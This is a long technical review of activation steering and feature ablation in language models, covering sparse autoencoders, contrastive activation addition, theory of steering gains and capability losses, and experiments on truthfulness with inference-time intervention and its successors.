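# Activation steering and feature ablation as ways to improve model performance

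## How activations are steered and features ablated, and what counts as an improvement

Activation steering and feature ablation change what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. Steering adds a chosen vector to those numbers, and ablation removes a feature from them. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers have used them to make language models answer more truthfully or flatter their users less, and to stop classifiers from relying on misleading cues.

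The results bear on an older dispute about whether a model that people can inspect must perform worse than one they can't. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one camp that thinks accuracy and explainability conflict, and so favours black boxes wherever accuracy matters, and another that thinks the conflict is rare in practice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes the second view and calls the necessary trade-off a myth. The gap can be small. Johansson and colleagues found that, on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, the best opaque model beat the main transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average.

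For language models, though, there is fairly direct evidence that making a model easier to interpret can make it worse at predicting text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most of the weights were zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The part of the model responsible for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But with the total number of parameters fixed, models with more zeros predicted text less well. The tradeoff was milder in larger models, but the team still thought such models were unlikely ever to match frontier models.

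Steering and ablation supply the evidence on the other side. Researchers edit the internals of a finished model, without constraining its training, and sometimes the model gets better. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, got more truthful answers by shifting a few dozen internal components. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, got a fairer classifier by deleting features that a person judged irrelevant. Neither result contradicts the sparse-model result, because inspecting a model after training is different from imposing interpretability on it during training. Even when interpretability is imposed during training, accuracy can fall or rise, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) examines cases of both and finds no contradiction between them.

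The gains may also have little to do with interpretability. An engineer can push a model along a direction without being able to explain what that direction does downstream, so a gain might come merely from access to the model's internals rather than from understanding them. Li and colleagues, for example, say they do not claim to understand mechanistically what their intervention does inside the model.

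### What there is to edit

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a plain sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

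residual stream after layer ℓ = token embedding + every attention output so far + every MLP output so far

Because everything adds, an experimenter can add one more term and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

Attention moves information between token positions through many heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. An activation is the vector at any one point in this computation, whether in the residual stream or inside a single head.

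Individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, the projection of an activation onto that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation makes the corresponding behaviour more likely. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, either in its strong form, which covers all concepts, or in its weak form, which covers some.

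A linear probe is the simplest way to find such a direction. It is a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations, such as those from answers marked true or false, and its weights form the direction. When Li and colleagues fitted one probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B, many did no better than chance, while the best classified 83.3% of unseen examples correctly. An accurate probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it, which is one reason for intervening.

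Probes require a concept that somebody already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Marks and colleagues,

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction of length one, called a feature, and each f is a coefficient for how active that feature is. The bias b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. People then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, but the error, which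 stays uninterpreted, still made up 1–15% of the variance.

### Adding a direction and taking one away

Steering replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The most common recipe for v is a difference of means, and its standard version for language models is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They start from two-option questions, for example whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question yields two prompts, identical except that one ends with the letter of the answer showing the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. They record the activation at that last letter in both, subtract, and average over all the questions:

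v = mean of [activation with the matching answer − activation with the opposite answer]

Whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. The experimenters then add αv at one layer, at every token position after the prompt. They chose the layer by trying all of them; in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. (Inference-time intervention uses the same formula inside selected attention heads rather than on the whole stream.)

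The strength has no common unit. An α of 2 may have a slight effect in one model and a destructive one in another, depending on the lengths of v and the activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of αv divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Most comparisons of strength across studies would need a similar measure.

Zero ablation sets a neuron's value or a feature's coefficient to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, so that it still contributes its usual amount but carries no information about the particular input. Mean ablation often disrupts the model less, because later layers may rarely receive a value of exactly zero. An experimenter can also ablate a direction v of length one by projecting it out, which means subtracting the component of x that lies along v.

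A three-dimensional example can show how these differ. In it, x = (3, 1, 2), v = (0, 1, 0), and an SAE has a feature that points along v. The feature's coefficient f is 0.8 on this input and 0.5 on average.

| Intervention | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 2 | x + αv | (3, 3, 2) |
| Projecting out v | x − (x·v)v | (3, 0, 2) |
| Zero-ablating the SAE feature | x − fv | (3, 0.2, 2) |
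| Mean-ablating the SAE feature | x − (f − 0.5)v | (3, 0.7, 2) |

Projection and SAE ablation remove different amounts of the same direction. Projection removes the entire component of x along v, which is 1. SAE ablation removes only 0.8, the feature's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction. The remaining 0.2 is in the other terms of the sum, in the error, the bias or another feature whose direction overlaps with v.

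Barez and colleagues describe two ways that happens in practice. In shrinkage, the penalty on large coefficients pushes them below their proper size, and the shortfall ends up in the error. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for the word "short" already carries some of the S direction. Ablating the general feature then removes nothing on that token, though a later layer may still be able to detect the S. Projection leaves no such residue along v, but it also removes part of every other feature that overlaps with v, and which error is worse depends on the case.

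Steering preserves the differences between inputs along v, while ablation by projection removes them. Steering a second input, (3, 5, 2), at α = 2 gives (3, 7, 2), which is still 4 units from the first one along v. Projection turns both inputs into (3, 0, 2), so later layers receive the same values for both. Steering therefore suits cases where someone wants more or less of a behaviour on every input, and ablation suits cases where the model should stop using a piece of information.

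### Measures of gain and cost

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can hide poor performance on some groups when a classifier relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a classifier is meant to tell professors from nurses but labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, its accuracy is 50%, because it gets only the male professors and female nurses right. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group with the lowest score, is 0%.

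The basic measure of the harm an intervention does to a language model is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a reference text. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. Li and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 2.16 for LLaMA-7B on a sample of web text, which gives a perplexity of about 8.7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely tokens. Some researchers use the steered model to compute the perplexity of ordinary text, and others use a second model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output. The second method is a less reliable guide to quality, since repetitive text can score well.

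KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes a model's next-token probabilities. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability before the intervention and q is its probability after. It is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't show whether a change made the predictions better or worse.

Papers usually measure general capability with a benchmark, most often MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the sciences to the humanities. Reports that steering did not lower MMLU scores need checking, because papers use different versions of the test. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions per subject, cut each to two options, and averaged the probability of the correct one. Raj measured accuracy, using 1,500 questions to choose the steering strength and another 1,500 to check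 it. A loss of about a point could easily go unnoticed in the smaller test.

Another language model now usually grades free-form answers. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how much of the target behaviour an answer showed. Such judges vary in how much trust they deserve. Li and colleagues checked theirs against blind human ratings and found that it slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness. Raj hid from the judge which answers came from a steered model, but never compared its scores with human ones. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) calibrated an automatic judge, but the judge failed, with a macro-F1 of 0.562 (an average over the rating categories, where 1 is perfect agreement).

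### What would show a real improvement

A gain should first of all hold on data that was not used to build the intervention, because the examples behind v, the layer and the strength can all be tuned. Raj's design, with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, is a good template. He builds the vectors on one set of examples, picks the layer on a second, chooses the strength that gives the largest gain within a fixed allowance for lost capability, and then freezes everything before a final test. The behavioural gains barely changed, averaging 0.125 in the validation data and 0.124 in the final test (on a scale where 1 is certainty of the target answer). However, of the 24 interventions that passed selection with an allowance of one percentage point, 23 kept their behavioural effect on new data but only 9 stayed within the allowance. Raj notes that cautious confidence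 bounds may explain part of this, but lost capability should still be measured on held-out data, just as gains are.

The steered or ablated model should also outperform a sensible baseline. The unmodified model is the weakest baseline available, because adding a sentence to the prompt might produce the same gain without any steering or ablation.

Any large enough push changes a model's output, so experimenters compare their vector with random ones to test whether its direction matters. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Li and colleagues scored models by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Steering in a random direction raised the score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%.

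Comparing a steering vector with a random one is a necessary control, but a fairly easy one to pass. Luo and colleagues point out that in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so outperforming it shows only that the chosen direction is better than an arbitrary one. They also argue that the two vectors should be scaled to produce the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, rather than to the same length as is usual, because vectors of equal length can disturb the output to very different degrees.

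Their harder control swaps the two sides of contrast pairs at random and rebuilds the vector, which keeps the examples and the arithmetic but scrambles the labels. In Qwen3-14B, a CAA vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) beat all 320 random directions. It also beat all but 4 of 320 scrambled vectors, just short of the strict threshold the team had set in advance. But scrambling can leave a vector similar to the real one. A quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector (1 means the same direction), and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8. Failing this control is therefore weak evidence against a vector, but passing it is stronger evidence for one than beating random vectors. On average, Raj's vectors did beat random, scrambled and KL-matched controls, though with only 20 draws of each kind at each setting.

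Evaluations also have to test abilities that an intervention was not tuned to preserve, because checking only the protected benchmarks can miss losses elsewhere. Raj tuned his interventions to spare MMLU and two other benchmarks. With an allowed drop of three points on those benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K, an unprotected set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The exact size of the GSM8K drop is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions.

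## What theory predicts about gains and damage

Choosing a steering strength within a fixed limit on lost capability, as Raj did, makes sense only if gains exceed damage over some range of strengths. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason to expect such a range in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. In their analysis, when the steering vector is small, the target behaviour improves roughly in proportion to the vector's length, while the model's ability to answer unrelated questions falls with the square of that length. Cutting the vector to a tenth of its length would then leave about a tenth of the gain and a hundredth of the loss.

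### Linear gain

A language model computes a logit for each possible next token by taking the dot product of the last activation with a fixed vector u for that token. The token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If steering in earlier layers changes the last activation by δ, it multiplies each token's probability by exp(δ·u) before normalization.

Wolf and colleagues assume that the length of δ is λα, so that it grows in proportion to the steering strength α. They also assume that δ separates the answers that show the target behaviour from those that don't. Measured along δ, every target answer lies beyond every other answer by at least a margin Δ. Steering then multiplies the odds of a target answer by at least exp(Δλα). Their score B is the probability of a target answer minus the probability of any other, so it runs from −1 to 1, and rewriting the odds in terms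 of B gives

B(α) ≥ tanh(½Δλα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the score without steering. (The theorem as printed lacks the ½ that its proof arrives at, but the shape is the same.) The function tanh is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. With Δλ = 1 and a starting score of −0.5, the guaranteed score is −0.05 at strength 1, 0.42 at 2, 0.74 at 3 and 0.90 at 4. The first two steps add nearly half a point each and the fourth adds only 0.16. A model that almost never gives the target answer starts on the flat left end of the curve, and needs a sizeable push before much happens.

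The theorem requires a margin that holds for every pair of answers, which is a strong assumption. A relaxed version allows a few improbable answers to lie on the wrong side, but its guarantee holds only up to some steering strength, because steering raises the odds of those answers exponentially too. The team also concludes that a strong enough vector can force an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. This conclusion is less well supported, since it requires δ to keep growing at very large strengths and the team observed steady growth only at small ones.

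### Quadratic loss

There is no particular reason for a vector against racism to raise the probability of right answers about international law rather than wrong ones. Wolf and colleagues therefore treat its effect on such answers as random noise, and an example shows why this noise does little damage when it is small. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 90%. Steering raises the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of its odds) by 1 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The probability becomes 96% on the first half and 77% on the second, so the average falls by 3.6 points. The average would fall by 0.9 points if the noise were half as large, and by 13.3 points if it were twice as large.

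Doubling the steering vector's length roughly quadruples the loss because the first-order effects cancel across questions. On any single question, even a small vector can help or hurt in proportion to its length. The cancellation requires noise with no preferred direction. If the steering vector overlaps with a direction the model needs for arithmetic, the loss on arithmetic grows in proportion to the vector's length, even when the vector is small.

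What the team actually proves about helpfulness is weaker than this picture. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the probability of the correct answer:

P(α) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · t · (1 + ½k²α²)]

Here P₀ is the probability without steering, k measures the size of the noise, and t is a slack factor that is at most ½ in the paper's results. The ceiling falls quadratically near zero steering strength, but it starts above the model's original performance. With P₀ = 0.7 and t = ½, it is 0.82 with no steering. For the values of k that fit the paper's data, it falls to the original performance only at a strength somewhere between 2 and 4. At lower strengths, the true probability could lie anywhere under the ceiling, so the theorem doesn't establish whether steering is harmful or safe. It does imply that strong steering must do harm, and in the limit the average on four-option questions falls to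 25%, the level of guessing.

The evidence that helpfulness falls quadratically at small strengths therefore comes mainly from experiments. The team steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered its chat version the opposite way. The behaviour score followed a tanh curve as steering strength changed, and the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects roughly followed a parabola centred near zero strength. At a strength of 2.5, the behaviour had changed markedly in every case, and the team judged that the loss of helpfulness was still fairly small.

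The theory predicted the shape of the gain better than its slope. Estimates of Δλ from the activations ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, while the values that fitted the behaviour ranged from 0.5 to 3. The two estimates of the noise were closer, at 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.33 to 0.66. An engineer would still have to find the right steering strength by trial and error.

Averaging also explains some of the straightness. In the test on harmful requests, the model always chose its most probable token, so in theory each request should flip between refusal and compliance at a single steering strength. Different requests flip at different strengths, so the average over the dataset changes gradually even if the response to each request changes abruptly.

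### Choosing a strength

Suppose the gain is 4α and the loss is 0.5α², in the same units. The net gain, 4α − 0.5α², peaks at α = 4, where its slope, 4 − α, is zero. The last column of the table shows what happens if the gain stops growing at 10.

| Strength α | Gain | Loss | Net gain | Net gain if the gain stops at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 | −8 |
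| 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 | −22 |

In the simple case, the net gain peaks at 8 points when α = 4 and falls to zero at α = 8. Half the best strength gives three-quarters of the peak net gain with a quarter of the loss, so it is safer to err on the low side. The best strength depends on how much someone minds losing capability. If each lost point counts double, the loss becomes α², the best strength drops to 2, and the peak net gain drops to 4.

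Saturation also lowers the optimal strength. If the gain is capped at 10, the best strength is 2.5, where the gain first reaches the cap, and the net gain is about 6.9. Anyone who extrapolated the straight line and chose a strength of 4 would get less than a third of that net gain. The tanh curve implies this kind of saturation because the score can't exceed 1.

Abrupt collapse is harder to plan for because measurements at lower strengths may give no warning of it. If a model starts repeating itself at a strength of 3.5, a parabola fitted to strengths up to 3 can still peak at 4. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness first rises and then falls as the strength of inference-time intervention increases, which fits the general prediction but doesn't show that the loss is specifically quadratic.

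*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a more detailed theory of next-token probabilities. It assumes for simplicity that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. The theory predicts a range of steering strengths in which off-target tokens begin to lose probability while target tokens are still gaining it. If real models behave like the idealised one, that range would be a natural place to set α.

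### Pushing activations out of their normal range

The tanh formula has no room for collapse of the target behaviour itself, because B approaches 1 however long the vector gets. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer an account in which too much steering can undo its own effect. They suppose that a model's activations normally lie near a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional region within the much larger space of possible activations. The later layers learned to process activations from that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which stays close to the manifold for a while and then leaves it, and the later layers handle the result less and less reliably. (Methods that keep the length of the activation fixed are one attempt to limit the departure.)

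One test of this separates preference from utility. Each prompt comes with two written answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is the log-odds of the positive answer against the negative one, and utility is the log-odds that the model produces either of them. If steering lowers the probability of the positive review from 0.006 to 0.0009 and that of the negative review from 0.002 to 0.0001, the odds in favour of the positive review rise from 3 to 9, while the combined probability falls from 0.008 to 0.001. The utility measure is crude, because a model would also lose utility if it wrote a different but good review.

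The model behind their curves is

preference = (sα + h) · D(α) + c
utility = h′ · D(α) + c′

where s is the effect of steering per unit of strength, h, h′, c and c′ are constants, and D is a validity factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the activation moves away from the manifold. While D stays near 1, preference is a straight line and utility barely changes. Once D drops, it drags both down. Usefulness survives, on this account, when the steering direction runs along the manifold for long enough to change the preference, and when it has almost no component along whatever direction utility depends on.

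The formula chosen for D is also quadratic near its peak, so the two theories agree at small steering strengths. This agreement is weak evidence for either theory, because almost any smooth curve is roughly quadratic near its maximum. It matters more whether the unsteered model is exactly at the maximum. Xu and colleagues found that it isn't always, because slight steering raised utility in some cases.

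The measured curves had the expected stages in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose in a straight line, bent, and levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined on either side. For steering vectors, the fitted formulas explained an average of 96–98% of the variance in preference and 98–99% in utility. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters and the researchers refitted them on test examples instead of predicting the new curve from the old one. They also assumed that a manifold exists and did not measure any activation's distance from it. The fits therefore support the shape of the trade-off much more than the geometric explanation for it.

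When Wolf and colleagues scaled the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning up and down, they got similar curves. This suggests that the trade-off comes from moving a model far from its trained state by any method, not only by adding vectors. They expect fine-tuning at its usual strength to preserve helpfulness better than steering, because it makes many small corrections rather than one large change.

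### Inputs that move the wrong way

Both theories assume that the steering vector points in a useful direction for the input at hand, but a mean of activation differences may not. Suppose a behaviour arises in two kinds of question, and the activation difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the opposite answer is (4, 1) for one kind and (−2, 1) for the other. With equal numbers of each, the mean is (1, 1). Its cosine is 0.86 with the first difference and −0.32 with the second, so adding it pushes activations on the second kind of question slightly away from the target. More examples of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same mean.

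Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that such failures were common in practice. A vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and some vectors stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt. According to Braun's (2025) summary of their results in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. This was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models tested, so the difficulty seemed to come mostly from the behaviour or its dataset.

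Braun looked for properties of the activations that would predict the effect of steering. He built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 question pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. He measured how much steering changed the gap between the logits of the answer that matched the behaviour and the opposite answer. The gap moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and at 50% the sign of the steering vector doesn't help predict which way a given answer will move.

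Braun tested two predictors of steering's effect. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. Separability is the distance between the average activations for matching and opposite answers, divided by their typical spread along the steering direction. Both had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Activations for matching and opposite answers formed separate clusters along the vector for the behaviours easiest to steer, but overlapped heavily for the hardest.

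These predictors can be computed from the activations already collected to build a CAA vector. But the evidence for them is limited to correlations across 36 behaviours in one small model, and no behaviours were held out to test the predictions. The predictors also rank behaviours without identifying which inputs will fail, which someone deploying a vector would most want to know.

Braun argues that a single direction fits some behaviours badly because the model represents them non-linearly. For behaviours that were hard to steer, trained classifiers found other directions along which the two sets of activations hardly overlapped. This is weak evidence about how the model represents those behaviours, because Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations he had used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points,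 whatever their labels.

Vectors built from seven types of contrast prompt differed widely, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 for the same behaviour, yet they performed about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the failures come from the behaviour rather than the prompts. Some of the prompts added instructions or worked examples to bring out the behaviour more strongly. Adding instructions made the activation differences agree much more closely in direction, probably because every pair then shared the same contrast in wording, but it did not make steering more reliable. A high average cosine between these differences is therefore a sign of reliable steering only in comparison with other vectors built from the same type of prompt.

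## Experiments on truthfulness with inference-time intervention

Truthfulness is hard to improve with a single steering vector. A model can be wrong about a superstition, a misquotation and a point of logic for different reasons, and Braun's results suggest that one direction works poorly for such mixed behaviours. Even so, the best-known early success with steering was on truthfulness. In 2023 Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention (ITI) to double the TruthfulQA score of a small instruction-following model. Other teams have since modified the method and rerun it on newer models, with much less consistent results.

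### The method step by step

TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, has 817 questions in 38 categories. On average a question comes with 3.2 true reference answers and 4.1 false ones. ITI uses them as follows:

1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its reference answers, and record the activation of every attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B, the main test model, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers.
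2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, using four-fifths of the examples. Rank the heads by how well their probes do on the other fifth.
3. Keep the top K heads. For each one, take the direction θ from the mean activation on false answers to the mean on true answers, scaled to length one. Also compute σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
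4. While the model writes an answer, replace each selected head's activation a with a′ = a + ασθ. Repeat this for every token.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15. The factor σ makes the shift proportional to how much each head's activations normally vary along θ. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the shift is 15 × 0.2 = 3. Fifteen standard deviations is far beyond anything the head would produce by itself, so ITI is a small intervention only in that it edits fewer than 5% of the heads.

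The shift never depends on the question. Each head writes to the residual stream through a fixed matrix Q, and because matrix multiplication is linear,

Q(a + ασθ) = Qa + ασQθ

The first term is the head's ordinary output. The second is a constant, so an engineer can sum it over a layer's selected heads and store the total as a bias in the model's weights. The edited model then needs practically no extra computation to run. likenneth released *honest llama2 chat 7B*, a Llama 2 model with the intervention built in this way, and jujipotle released a 70-billion-parameter version.

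Because the shift is constant, ITI also changes the model's activations as much on questions the model would have answered correctly as on those it would have gotten wrong.

The motivation for ITI was a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B and the accuracy of the model's generated answers. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has information about what is true but fails to express it. But the two accuracies come from different tasks. A probe classifies finished answers as true or false, and because 56% of the reference answers are false (4.1 of every 7.3), it could reach 56% accuracy by calling every answer false. Generating an answer is harder because the model has to produce a true one from among many possible answers. Some gap would therefore exist even if the model expressed all the information it has about what is true.

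### Results on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Li and colleagues calculated the scores below by multiplying the share of answers that were truthful by the share that were informative. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Combined score without ITI (%) | Combined score with ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with a few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 51.4 |
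| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 |

(In their abstract, Li and colleagues call Alpaca's combined score "truthfulness", which has led some readers to take it for the share of true answers.)

Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions with truthful answers before the test question, did better than ITI on LLaMA-7B by 6 points. Adding ITI to the few-shot prompt gained only another 1.9 points. However, ITI's LLaMA-7B result needed only 5% of the benchmark, or about 40 questions with their reference answers.

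With ITI, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The test counts a question as correct when the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. If ITI had made true statements generally more probable than false ones, this accuracy should have risen along with the quality of the written answers. ITI seems more likely to have changed the kind of answer the model starts to write, for example a cautious one instead of a confident one.

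Li and colleagues compared their intervention with steering in a random direction and found that the direction mattered. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.48 and perplexity from about 8.7 to 11.9. That is a substantial increase for an intervention meant to leave the model's other behavior unchanged.

Stronger steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, a reply the prompt allowed when the model was unsure. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and they considered it when choosing the steering strength.

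Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, later reran ITI on LLaMA-7B, also with 40 training questions. They found a smaller gain, from 23.0% to 28.6%, and a larger rise in cross-entropy, from 2.22 to 2.71. Adding ITI to a few-shot prompt produced no gain (39.5% without ITI and 39.4% with it).

### What a TruthfulQA score measures

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, which is only a small part of truthfulness. It barely tests whether a model invents citations or gets obscure dates wrong. Many of its questions also have a false premise, so making a model more sceptical in general will tend to raise its score. ICTNLP, the research group that developed one of ITI's successors, gives the example "What UFO report was later proved to involve aliens?" The unsteered model listed famous sightings, while the steered one replied that there was no widely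 accepted scientific evidence for any of them. The steered answer is better, but the same scepticism would hurt on a question whose true answer sounds unlikely.

The scoring can also count a correct answer as uninformative. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 graded two answers to the question of what happens if you rub an old lamp. It graded the answer that a genie comes out as false and informative. It graded the correct answer, that nothing usually happens, as true and uninformative. For some questions the benchmark's own best answer is "I have no comment", which also counts as uninformative.

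A more serious problem is that the combined score rewards evasion. Suppose a model gives informative answers to all of 100 questions and gets 30 right. Its score is 30% × 100% = 30%. If it replaces 35 of its wrong answers with "I have no comment", it is truthful on 65 questions and informative on 65, so its score rises to 65% × 65%, or about 42%. This gain is nearly as large as the one ITI achieved on LLaMA-7B, although the model has produced no new correct answers.

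ITI's gain wasn't necessarily all evasion. In the rerun by Wang, Chen and colleagues, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 23.9% to 32.8%. If their combined score is the product of the truthful and informative shares, like Li and colleagues', the share of informative answers must have fallen from about 96% to 87%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative could then be between 20% and 24% without ITI and between 20% and 33% with it, so the rerun is compatible with either a real improvement or none.

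Wang, Chen and colleagues found that larger LLaMA models gave the evasive answer "I have no comment" more often, so much so that steering did not work well above 7 billion parameters unless they also used a few-shot prompt. Even with the prompt, their own method raised the 65-billion-parameter model's combined score only from 48.8% to 50.4%, although its truthful answers rose from 58.1% to 72.3%.

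Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to grade TruthfulQA answers, and OpenAI has since retired it. When Wang, Chen and colleagues switched to OpenAI's recommended replacement, the unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 23% instead of 30.5%. Scores from papers that used different grading models are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same questions.

Ten human experts also rated answers. With inference-time intervention, LLaMA-7B's truthfulness rose from 24.0% to 58.0% according to the automatic judge, but from 23.4% to 47.9% according to the experts. The judge's score was close to the experts' for the unsteered model but about 10 points higher for the steered one, which inflated the measured gain. For Llama 2 Chat, the gain was slightly larger in the experts' ratings than in the judge's, at 14.0 points against 11.5.

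*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports a worse case. Sun trained a small adapter that adjusts a model's output probabilities, and had different judges grade the answers with and without it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the adapter scored 1 point above the unmodified model, but it scored 3 points below when the same judge was given a more detailed grading prompt. With Qwen 235B as the judge, it scored 21 points below. The adapter isn't a form of activation steering, but the same doubt applies to any method whose gain depends on a single automatic judge.

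Contamination is harder to assess. ITI and its successors usually take their directions from one part of TruthfulQA and test them on another. The two parts share categories but no questions, so a vector can capture what misconception questions have in common and still fail elsewhere. Sun tried to measure the effect of direct overlap and reports that the adapter gained 7.5 points after training on data that covered 27% of TruthfulQA, but only 1 point after training on a different dataset. But another of Sun's experiments with the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that contamination inflated the gain sixfold is weakly supported.

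### Methods with more than one direction

Most of ITI's successors start from the suspicion that one direction per head is too few. Wang, Chen and colleagues computed a separate true-minus-false direction for every question and found that the directions formed clusters. Those for questions about confused identities lay close together, for instance, and those for logical falsehoods lay elsewhere. Their method, ACT, builds one set of probes and steering vectors for each cluster. It also adjusts the strength to

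α(1 − p + β)

where p is the probe's estimate that the current activation is already truthful and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, an activation with p = 0.9 gets a push of 0.2α, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.9α.

With half of TruthfulQA as training data, ACT raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 23.1% to 42.3%, while the best version of ITI reached 29.9% under the same conditions. Adding only adaptive strength to a version of ITI that scored 27.6% raised its score to 29.7%, and adding only several directions raised it to 40.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from having more directions. Some of ACT's gain may come from editing more heads, since it picks a new set for each cluster, but it disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text less than the best version of ITI did (a cross-entropy of 2.43 against 2.88).

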